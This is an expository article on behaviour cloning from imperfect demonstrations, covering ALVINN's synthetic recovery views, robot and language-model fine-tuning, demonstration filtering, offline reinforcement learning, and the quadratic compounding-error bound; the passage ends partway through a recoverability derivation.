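# Behaviour cloning from suboptimal demonstrations and the compounding of its errors

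## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning is a machine-learning method that trains a program to do a task by imitating recordings of a person or another program doing it. The recordings pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took in it, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations, and one of the oldest. A neural network learned to steer a van this way around 1990. Engineers now use it to train robot arms, and developers of language models use it under the name "supervised fine-tuning".

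Learning from recorded behaviour is attractive because demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where demonstrating a grasp is simple but designing a formula that rewards the right behaviour can be hard. But demonstrators make mistakes, which the learned policy may reproduce, and the policy never copies the demonstrator exactly. A small departure can lead it into a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to err again.

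### States, actions and policies

Suppose a program steers a car along a winding road, setting the steering angle ten times a second. The *state* is everything about the car and the road that affects what happens next: position in the lane, heading, speed and the bend ahead. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s. One run of the policy, a *rollout*, produces a *trajectory*, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, … of states and actions. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps, so a one-minute drive has H = 600.

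Suppose that every step earns a *reward* r, say 1 if the car is inside its lane and 0 if not. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so a faultless minute scores 600. Wind, traffic and chance differ from one drive to the next, and the fair way to compare two policies is by their expected return,

J(π) = E[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)],

where the average runs over the trajectories that π produces.

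A policy also determines which states the car gets into. A careful driver spends nearly every step close to the middle of the lane, while a drunk driver often drifts onto the verge. A policy's *state distribution* is the share of its steps spent in each state. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases a model handles in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. This assumption fails in driving because the program's steering determines what the camera shows next. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches is called *covariate shift*.

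Behaviour cloning, then, trains a policy by supervised learning to predict, from each recorded state, the action the demonstrator took there. The usual objective picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

−Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded pairs of state and action. Where the policy outputs a single number such as a steering angle, the squared difference between the two angles can take the place of the logarithm. The result is the *cloned policy*. Its *imitation error*, ε, is the chance per step that it departs from the demonstrator's action, measured on states the demonstrator visits. The last clause is easy to read past. If the demonstrator never drove on the verge, ε carries no information about what the cloned policy does there.

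This objective contains no reward. Reinforcement learning requires one, because the policy acts, collects rewards, and is adjusted to raise J(π). A car trained this way would have to leave the road many times, preferably in simulation, before it learned to stay on it. Reward learning infers a reward function from demonstrations or from comparisons between trajectories, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise it. One such method, D-REX, gets its comparisons by adding noise to a cloned policy.

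### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to drive the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. As he reported in *ALVINN* (1988), the first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a human driver. Each image was paired with the curvature that would bring the van back to the road centre seven metres ahead. The trained network drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train next on real images recorded while a person drove, but recognised that the network would need to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving. The artificial images had provided examples of recovery because they showed the road from a wide variety of positions and angles.

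Training "on-the-fly" followed within a few years, and Pomerleau described it in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove the van at about four miles per hour. The network, which had only five hidden units, took the current camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and was trained to output the person's current steering direction. This is behaviour cloning. Its difficulty is that the network will sometimes stray when it drives, but a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to recover.

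Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and moved nearby pixels further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. This turned one frame into fifteen, the outermost showing the road from 1.75 metres off the driver's line. Each shifted image also needed a new steering label, because the driver's own would have sent the displaced van along the edge of the road. An earlier paper, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes how to calculate the label from the point a fixed distance ahead that the driver was steering towards. The new label is the steering direction that brings the displaced van to that point. The method in that paper also rotated the images by up to six degrees.

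Pomerleau also worried that a long straight stretch would make the network lose its ability to take bends. He therefore kept a store of 200 images and replaced fifteen at a time, ten with the lowest network error and five chosen at random. The random replacements limited the effect of the driver's mistakes. A momentary wrong turn of the wheel produced an example that the network could not fit, and such examples would have slowly filled the store if only well-learned images were replaced. After about fifty rounds, or about five minutes, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reported speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

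Neither of the two on-the-fly papers compares the van's driving with and without the shifted images, so the only evidence for the remedy is that the whole system worked. The recovery examples were calculated from geometry, and the driver supplied only the starting point. This is possible for a road because one can calculate both what the camera would have shown from a metre to the left and what a sensible driver would do there, but few other tasks allow both calculations.

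### Robots and language models

In robot manipulation, people operate a robot remotely, and their recorded movements become the training data. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports 207,030 hours of collection across some 20,000 task records, compared with ALVINN's five minutes. Much current work starts from a large model that already turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and fine-tunes it for a specific task. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes one such model, π0.5, as still widely used more than a year after its release, though the entry it reports on used an agent based on a language model, GPT-6 Astra, for 14 tasks.

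For a language model, the state is the prompt together with the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon is the length of the response. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a demonstrated response. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over steps, which is the cloning objective given above. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning. The demonstrator may be a human writer or another model. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the demonstrator is often imperfect when the aim is to train long chains of reasoning.

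ALVINN's difficulty also arises when models are trained to operate websites. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the states in the training data come from the teacher's behaviour, not the student's. In use, the student continues from its own earlier output, and in the worst case the loss from its errors grows with the square of the number of steps.

### What makes a demonstration suboptimal

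A driver who sneezes and jerks the wheel has made a random slip; the same driver would steer correctly on another pass through the same bend. The *demonstrator mistake rate*, δ, is the probability of such a slip at each step. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) models the demonstrated action as the intended action plus an error drawn at random in each state. When the errors are independent and favour no direction, the recorded actions scatter around the intended one, and this scatter is a sign that some of them contain errors.

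A habit does not make the data inconsistent, because a driver who cuts every left-hand bend does so in every recording. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. A standard model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return. It treats each day's choice as independent, so if the person's goal is known, it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential to whole policies. The four walks are then evidence about which policy the person follows, and the model predicts route A. Habits can also come from outside the person. If the video reaches a robot's operator late, as the Maniformer team describes, the operator overshoots, waits for the picture to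 catch up and corrects, and all of this enters the recording of a successful grasp.

Large datasets add a mixture of people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected 50 demonstrations per task from each of six operators: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They note that lower skill can show itself as longer trajectories, noisier movement or missed grasps. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, whose motivating case is driving data from many motorists, give demonstrator i an unknown expertise level αᵢ between 0 and 1 and model the data as

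ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ_opt(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_sub(s, a),

where ρ_opt and ρ_sub are the distributions of state-action pairs under an optimal and a suboptimal policy. The formula is convenient but strict: all demonstrators share the same two components and differ only in the proportions. Two motorists with different bad habits do not fit it.

Some demonstrations fail. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) lists failed attempts among the ordinary defects of real data, and Mandlekar and colleagues built a diagnostic dataset with two demonstrations from each starting position, one that puts a can in the bin and one that leaves it on the floor. Plain behaviour cloning cannot distinguish the successes from the failures, because its loss treats every recorded action as correct.

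Even a skilled demonstrator can produce a poor recording by acting on something the sensors missed. The Maniformer team placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view. The operators, who were in the room, could see the block and always reached with the nearer arm. The policy trained on their demonstrations chose the nearer arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look during the demonstrations, the resulting policy chose correctly 100% of the time.

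### Matching the demonstrator and doing the task well

Three policies are in play, as Sagheb and Losey stress: the ideal policy π* that the demonstrator is trying to convey, the policy π_D that the demonstrator actually follows, and the learned policy π̂. The shortfall of the learned policy splits accordingly:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_D)] + [J(π_D) − J(π̂)].

Behaviour cloning reduces only the performance gap between the demonstrator and the clone, not the gap between an optimal policy and the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues measure success by the gap between demonstrator and clone, and explicitly do not assume that the demonstrator is optimal. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this gap goes to zero, but the demonstrator's own shortfall from optimal is unchanged. The gap can also be negative, which means the clone performs better than the demonstrator. For example,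 a cloned driver that did not reproduce the swerves caused by the demonstrator's sneezes would match the recordings less closely but keep to its lane better.

A small imitation error also does not guarantee that the second bracket is small, because ε counts errors only in states the demonstrator visited. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up in execution. Mandlekar and colleagues encountered this problem when choosing among versions of a policy saved during training. Choosing the version with the lowest error on held-out data, as is usual in supervised learning, gave policies that did worse at the task than the best ones from the same run.

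How well a policy does also depends on the reward used to judge it. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations from the experienced and inexperienced operators in Mandlekar's study, who placed a square nut on a rod in simulation. The inexperienced operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration. With 100 demonstrations from each group and a limit of 25 seconds, policies trained on the experienced operators succeeded in 55% of attempts, and those trained on the inexperienced operators in 35%. With a limit of 100 seconds, the rates were 57% and 52%. Much of the apparent failure under the shorter limit was slowness copied from the operators, and whether slowness is a fault cannot be determined from the recordings alone.

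## What a cloned policy takes from imperfect demonstrators

### From recorded pairs to a policy

Training starts by splitting every demonstration into state-action pairs and pooling them, with no record of which run a pair came from or what happened next. A neural network with parameters θ takes in a state and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. The training program draws a batch of pairs, uses a *loss* to measure how far the network's outputs are from the recorded actions, and changes θ slightly to lower the loss. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times, and the resulting network is the cloned policy.

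For a network that outputs a single action π_θ(s), the usual choice is the squared-error loss:

L(θ) = average of (π_θ(s) − a)².

A network that outputs probabilities uses the logarithmic loss given earlier, here written as the average of −log π_θ(a | s).

If every recording shows the same action in a given state, both losses lead to that action. They part ways when demonstrators disagree.

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and half the drivers steer left of it (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network that outputs the single number x has an average squared error of

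½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

If half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (x = −1) and half steer right (x = +1), a policy that always outputs the same action x has a mean squared error of x² + 1. This is smallest at x = 0, which drives the car into the obstacle. Passing safely on either side has a loss of 2, twice that of the collision. The mean of the recorded actions always minimises squared error, so if 60% of the demonstrations went left, the action with the lowest loss would only move to −0.2.

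Under the logarithmic loss, the network assigns probability q to left and 1 − q to right. The loss, −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), is smallest at q = ½, and a policy that draws its action from these probabilities passes on one side or the other. In general, this loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the recorded frequencies. But the network must also be able to represent two separate peaks. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the network can only output a single bell curve, the logarithmic loss also centres that curve on the mean.

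*Physical AI* describes several ways to give it that ability. One sorts the actions into bins, predicts a bin and then adds a small correction. Another, flow matching, turns random numbers into an action over about ten small steps, so different starting numbers can produce actions that pass the obstacle on different sides. The policy must also keep to its choice, since a car that chose a side again ten times a second could swerve back and forth and hit the obstacle. Many policies therefore output a short sequence of actions at once, which helps with consistency but does not by itself prevent averaging.

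Datres and colleagues tested how much this matters on four simulated navigation tasks, in which 2, 4 or 16 routes led past obstacles. A policy trained with a regression loss followed the average of the routes and never succeeded. Policies able to represent several routes found nearly all of them, yet succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts on the two 16-route tasks. These policies turn random numbers into routes smoothly, so numbers between those that produce two valid routes can produce a path between the routes, through an obstacle. On a real robot that had to grasp tissue in one of two ways, regression scored 0%. A policy that had learned only one of the two ways still scored 85%, because the task needs only one valid grasp.

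Disagreement of this kind is rare in the standard simulated benchmarks. Datres and colleagues estimated that five of them average between 1.0 and 1.23 distinct actions per state. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared regression with flow-based policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network for both, and found a clear difference only on a few tasks that demand high precision. To test whether disagreement caused that difference, they replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Flow still scored higher, 72% to 64%. This casts some doubt on older evidence for the averaging problem. *Physical AI* cites an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, on which a clone able to represent several peaks succeeded 83.3% of the time and a squared-error clone 6.7%. Because that task also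 demands high precision, averaging may not be the main reason for the gap.

### When a clone beats its demonstrator

Averaging can also help. If a driver means to steer 0.3 but trembles equally to both sides, the recordings average 0.3 and the clone steers more steadily than the driver. If the driver always oversteers by 0.1, the recordings average 0.4, and more data only brings the clone closer to 0.4.

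When the actions are discrete, choosing the most probable one also removes the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose there are ten possible actions, and a demonstrator with a mistake rate of δ = 0.27 chooses evenly among the nine wrong ones when it errs. The right action then has a probability of 73% and each wrong one 3%. A clone that samples from these probabilities makes mistakes as often as the demonstrator, but one that always takes the most probable action makes none. This works even at δ = 0.8, where the right action has a probability of 20% and each wrong one about 9%, although it takes more recordings to tell the right action from the wrong ones in every state.

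Always taking the most probable action removes scattered mistakes, but it makes a mistake more frequent if most demonstrations share it. If 60% of the demonstrations cut a certain bend, a clone that samples its actions will cut the bend 60% of the time, while a clone that takes the most probable action will cut it every time.

Something similar can happen without the rule. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a robot tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the operators slid the bin into place, and in the other third they picked it up and repositioned it first. The policy trained on these demonstrations slid the bin every time, even though it samples its actions. Sliding had worked well when the operators recorded it, but the researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy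 failed in every attempt.

A clone that reproduces the recorded action frequencies exactly in every state earns the average return of the recordings, provided that it has unlimited data and sees the full state, including the step number. It starts in the same states as the demonstrators and chooses actions with the same frequencies, so its second states have the same distribution as theirs, and so on to step H. With several demonstrators, that average cannot exceed the return of the best one.

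*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for a single decision and then shows how to exceed it by lowering the model's *temperature*. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the actions the model has learned are most likely, and near zero the model always takes the most probable one. The paper proves that, at a low enough temperature, a clone beats a single demonstrator whose errors are uniformly random. The clone can also beat a group whose members are each reliable in different situations and act randomly elsewhere. With two such drivers and ten actions, the right action has a probability of 55% in every situation and each wrong one has 5%. The clone therefore acts correctly in every situation, although each driver is reliable in only some of them.

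Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training three networks on human games from Lichess, with players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500, above every player they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves in common positions did vary less, which makes the explanation plausible, but three networks are too few to establish it. They also acknowledge that the gain is limited, because removing errors does not produce moves that no demonstrator would have found.

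### How much the demonstrators' skill matters

The 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, whose datasets and code are known as robomimic, still has one of the cleanest designs. Each skill group had two operators and 100 demonstrations per task, so the groups did not differ in the amount of data or the number of people. The tasks were to put a can in a bin and to place a square nut on a rod. One clone received only the current state, while the other also had a memory of recent states. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

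| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100, adequate | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100, experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 200, inexperienced and experienced | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Whether mediocre demonstrations do harm depends on the kind of policy being trained. The operators' skill matters a great deal for the clone without memory. Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced ones made that clone worse, but it made the clone with memory better.

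On the nut task, the clone without memory succeeded 52.7% of the time when trained on 300 demonstrations from all six operators, and 78.7% of the time when trained on 200 from a single proficient one. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the six operators differ in style as well as in skill.

All these figures are somewhat high, since each is the best result among the versions saved during training. On the dataset that pairs each successful can demonstration with a failed one, a clone that matched the recorded frequencies would succeed half the time, but the clone without memory reached 64% and the one with memory 70%. Reporting only the best version may partly explain the difference.

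### Filtering and weighting demonstrations

If some demonstrations do harm, an obvious remedy is to give them less influence. Each recorded pair gets a weight wᵢ, and training minimises

−Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

A weight of zero deletes the pair, so filtering is a special case of weighting. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) notes that weights can apply to single pairs, segments or whole trajectories. Finding the weights is the hard part. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on selecting simulated demonstrations for robots, distinguishes methods that evaluate a demonstration by its own properties, such as smooth motion or steady progress, from those that evaluate it by its effect on the learned policy.

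Agia and colleagues take the latter approach. They train a policy on all the data, run it 25 times on a real robot (100 times in simulation), and mark each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). For each demonstration, they use gradients to estimate, without retraining, how giving it slightly more weight would change the probability of the actions taken in those runs. A demonstration scores well if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. They remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train a new policy on the rest.

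On the bin task this raised success from zero to between 84% and 88%, because the method traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. In another task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. The original policy had partly learned to choose by the colour of the background, and filtering raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each real-robot figure is based on 25 attempts, so one attempt changes it by four percentage points.

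Filtering did not always help. On robomimic's nut task, removing almost any demonstration lowered performance, while for lifting a cube about 15% of the data was enough. On the bin task, the rival method, which judges demonstrations by their own properties, wrongly rated the more variable pick-up demonstrations as poor and kept too many of the sliding ones. In simulation, it selected the demonstrations with the best skill labels, yet policies trained on them performed no better, and sometimes worse, than those trained on the demonstrations selected by Agia and colleagues' method.

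Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also use the policy's own runs, training a classifier to distinguish successes from failures. Selecting demonstrations with this classifier raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points over training on all of them. The classifier needs examples of both outcomes, so it could not help on the bin task, where every run failed. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates the influence of each demonstration, as Agia and colleagues do. With its selection method, a robot grasped a banana in 86.7% of attempts, against 56.7% with the best competing method.

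The methods of Agia and of Chen need a person or program to label each run as a success or failure, which is a small reward signal.

### Telling good from bad without a reward

The method of Pan, Lu and colleagues needs almost no such labels because it uses differences in skill between demonstrators. It builds on the model described earlier, in which a share αᵢ of demonstrator i's pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a worse one. The method has to find both the shares and the probability f(s, a) that a given pair is good.

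We can estimate f, the probability that a pair is good, from a classifier that predicts who recorded it. Suppose Anna and Ben record equal amounts of data, and 90% of Anna's pairs are good (α = 0.9) but only 10% of Ben's are (α = 0.1). Anna then recorded 90% of all the good pairs and 10% of all the bad ones, so the probability that she recorded a given pair is 0.1 + 0.8f. If the classifier puts that probability at 74%, f must be 0.8. Nobody has to label the pair as good or bad, because the recordings already include the demonstrators' names.

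In practice the shares are unknown as well, so the method alternates:

1. It sets each αᵢ to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains a network to output f(s, a). A formula like the one above converts f into a probability for each demonstrator, and the training loss penalises wrong guesses about who recorded the pair.
3. It counts every pair with f above 0.5 as good, and sets αᵢ to the fraction of demonstrator i's pairs that pass.
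4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and starts again from new random values if all the αᵢ end up nearly equal.
5. It asks an expert about a few pairs. The calculation separates two kinds of behaviour but cannot tell which kind is the good one, and if the expert's answers show that the labels are the wrong way round, the method swaps them.

Pan, Lu and colleagues turn the scores f into a reward, −log(1 − f), though the scores could also serve as weights in cloning. They train a policy on this reward by reinforcement learning and correct the scores as the policy produces new behaviour. The method therefore needs access to the environment or a simulator, but not to the true reward.

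The method was tested on simulated walking and swimming robots with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the four-legged Ant robot reached an average return of 6,085, compared with 1,342 for plain cloning. Cloning doesn't train in the environment, so a fairer comparison is GAIL, an older method that does but treats all demonstrations as good. GAIL reached 1,387. When skill ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the method's initial scores were much less reliable. Between 21% and 57% of the pairs it counted as good were bad, depending on the robot, though later corrections removed most of these errors.

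The tests closely match the method's assumptions. The demonstrators were artificial, each a mixture of pairs from the same two saved policies, which is the model that the method fits. The method also assumes that some pairs are certainly good and some certainly bad. During the correction stage, the researchers set the fraction of pairs to keep as good examples to the true average skill, which a user would not know. In the low-skill test on Ant, where that fraction was 0.1, setting it to 0.2 cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757. The method would also miss a bad habit that all demonstrators share equally, since such a habit doesn't help identify who made the recording.

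### When reward labels beat cloning

Offline reinforcement learning goes further and uses a reward for every recorded step. Like cloning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, but it estimates each action's expected return and prefers the actions with the highest estimates. It can therefore choose a rare good action over a common bad one, or join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. However, it may overrate actions that rarely appear in the recordings. Conservative versions counter this by lowering the estimates for such actions.

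Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two approaches. They assume that the total reward of a run is at most 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

(C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for cloning, and

√(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N for conservative offline reinforcement learning.

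Here N is the number of recorded steps, |S| is the number of states, and C measures how well the data cover optimal behaviour. C is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the data, so C = 1 for perfect demonstrations. As N grows, the second bound goes to zero for any finite C, but the first never falls below (C − 1)H/2. This term comes from copying the demonstrators' faults, and more data cannot remove it. The first bound is loose, however. A demonstrator who slips 10% of the time has a C of at least 1.11, so the term exceeds 1, the most that any policy can lose, once H passes about 18 steps.

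Mandlekar and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning and cloning on the same recordings, and which did better depended on where the data came from. On a mixture of good and bad runs produced by a partly trained program, the offline algorithm BCQ lifted a cube in 91.3% of attempts and cloning in 65.3%. On the nut task, with recordings from all six human operators, BCQ succeeded in 14.0% of attempts and cloning in 52.7%. Even with the paired successes and failures, where the reward labels should have helped most, plain cloning reached 64%, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL, another offline algorithm.

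Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to poor tuning. They trained cloning and CQL on the same successful scripted demonstrations of three robot tasks. Cloning succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts. CQL did no better overall with its default settings, but after tuning on the recorded data alone it reached 23.5%, 49.7% and 51.9%. On four robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering, worse at opening a door, and about the same on the other two.

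Their explanation for the wins is that many tasks have only a few critical states, such as a narrow doorway or the moment of grasping. Elsewhere many actions will do, and CQL can learn this from the reward, while a clone is still trained to reproduce whatever the demonstrator did. CQL's advantage grew when they trained it on the same amount of data from a noisy version of the script, including failed attempts. It then succeeded in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of attempts, far more often than a clone of the clean demonstrations. The two methods no longer had the same data, but the result shows that recorded failures can be worth having when each comes with a reward label.

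## How small errors add up over a long task

A cloned policy with a small imitation error ε can still fail on a long task, because every step is another chance to leave the states that the demonstrations cover. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total loss over a run can grow with the square of the horizon. They treat the demonstrator as an expert, so every departure from its behaviour counts as an error.

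### The quadratic bound

We assume that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so one step can lose at most 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in the states the expert reaches at that step. The imitation error ε is the average of ε_t over all H steps.

Now imagine that the expert drives while the cloned policy computes an action at every step but has no control over the car. Until the first disagreement, the cloned policy would have produced the same drive by itself. Let q_t be the chance of at least one disagreement in the first t steps. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, gives the proof in full, and a slightly simplified version has five lines:

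1. The expected loss at step t is at most q_t. Without a disagreement the cloned policy earns what the expert earns, and after one it loses at most 1.
2. q_t ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.
3. Adding up the steps gives J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ ε₁ + (ε₁ + ε₂) + … + (ε₁ + … + ε_H), where π_E is the expert's policy and π̂ the clone.
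4. Here ε₁ appears H times, ε₂ appears H − 1 times, and so on, so the right-hand side equals Hε₁ + (H − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_H.
5. Replacing every multiplier by H can only make the sum larger, so the loss is at most H(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H × Hε = εH².

One factor of H comes from the number of steps, because H steps with an error rate of ε produce εH errors on average. The second comes from line 4, which multiplies each error by the number of steps it can spoil. An error at step t can spoil that step and all H − t steps after it. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in line 4 is εH(H + 1)/2, about half the final bound.

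Line 1 of the proof is pessimistic because it treats everything after the first departure as lost. The proof also counts each action as either right or wrong, but a continuous action such as a steering angle never matches the expert's exactly. With continuous actions, the loss can grow exponentially with the length of the task. However, a policy trained with the logarithmic loss can have a better guarantee than εH².

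Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, independently reached the same order of loss by counting whole runs. At most a fraction εH of the expert's runs contain a disagreement, and each of those can lose at most H. If the expert varies its actions but the clone always takes the same action in a given state, their bound is much weaker, at 2√ε H². If the expert is close to optimal, the loss is at most 4εH³ plus the expert's own shortfall. With H = 100, neither of the last two bounds rules out losing the entire run unless ε is below 1 in 40,000.

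One reason to expect good experts to be easier to copy is that some disagreements with them don't affect performance. The imitation error, ε, counts these disagreements too. Suppose an optimal expert tosses a coin between two actions in every state. A clone that always takes the first action disagrees with the expert half the time, so ε = 0.5, but it performs just as well because both actions are optimal.

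### One hundred steps at one per cent

Suppose a cloned policy errs at 1% of steps (ε = 0.01) on a 100-step task. If it corrects each error immediately, it loses one step per error, so its average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

If errors cannot be corrected, only the steps before the first error count. The chance of a faultless run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance that step t is already lost is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average loss of 37 steps. The two 37s match because εH = 1 here. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons, still with ε = 0.01.

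| Steps in the task (H) | Steps lost, errors put right at once | Chance of a faultless run | Steps lost, errors never put right | εH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 37 | 100 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 402 | 2,500 |

The permanent loss grows about twentyfold from 10 steps to 50, then more slowly, because a run of H steps cannot lose more than H. For the same reason, the bound εH² is uninformative once ε reaches 1/H. At 100 steps, the bound already allows the loss of the whole run.

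Sokolov uses a task with three states to show that no better proof could lower the bound, even though the permanent loss in these figures is never much more than half of εH². The task can be pictured as a car starting at a fork. The expert takes the left-hand road and drives straight on for the rest of the run. On the right-hand road the expert would turn round, but it never goes there, so no recording shows this. Each action that differs from the expert's adds 1 to the loss.

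Suppose the clone mistakenly takes the right-hand road with probability εH and drives straight on afterwards, whichever road it is on. In states the expert visits, it errs only at the fork, which is one step in H, so its imitation error is εH/H = ε. But when it takes the right-hand road, it is wrong at all H steps, so its expected loss is εH × H = εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone matches the expert in 99.9% of the recorded steps but is wrong at every step in a tenth of its runs.

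Errors can also accumulate without any single large mistake. Sokolov describes an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program labels the items of a sequence, using its previous label as an input. The correct label never changes, but at each step the program has a 1% chance of switching from its previous label. In training, the previous label is always correct, so the error rate is 1%. When the program runs by itself, a switch makes every later label wrong until another switch reverses it. Over 100 steps it makes about 29 errors on average, compared with the one expected from its training error rate. For H steps and a small error rate ε, the number of errors is close to εH²/2.

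Translation programs that generate a sentence word by word face the same mismatch, because they receive the correct previous words in training but have to rely on their own in use. Sokolov mentions the hypothesis that this causes some of their hallucinations, which are fluent output with no basis in the source text.

### Recoverability

The car on the wrong road only had to turn round. The clone lost the whole run because it had never seen anyone do so, which is a different problem from driving off a cliff. *Recoverability*, written μ, separates the two. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let V_E(s) be the expected reward from state s to the end of the run with the expert in control, and let Q_E(s, a) be the same quantity when the first action is a and the expert acts from then on. Then μ is the smallest number for which

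V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) ≤ μ

for every action a, at every step and in every state the learner can reach. Despite the name, a high μ means that errors are hard to repair.

With rewards between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and H. In the 100-step example, μ = 1 if every error can be corrected immediately, and μ = 100 if none can, since an error at the first step then loses the reward for the whole run. If a car drifts out of its lane and the expert needs five steps to bring it back, μ is about 5. At the fork, μ is 1 because the wrong turn loses one step's reward and the expert would make no further errors.

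Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly suggests reading H in the quadratic bound as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can propagate. This may be much shorter than the run. An hour's drive has 36,000 steering decisions, but a small swerve in the first minute has no effect on the last minute.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used μ to prove a second bound. Their proof compares runs in which the learned policy acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. With t = 0 the expert drives throughout, and with t = H the learned policy does. Moving the handover back by one step replaces one expert action with a learned one, in a state that the learned policy itself has reached, and the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the two actions agree,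 nothing changes. If they differ, the replacement costs at most μ. Adding up the H replacements gives

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ με′H,

where ε′ is the chance per step that the learned policy departs from the expert's action *in the states the learned policy reaches*.

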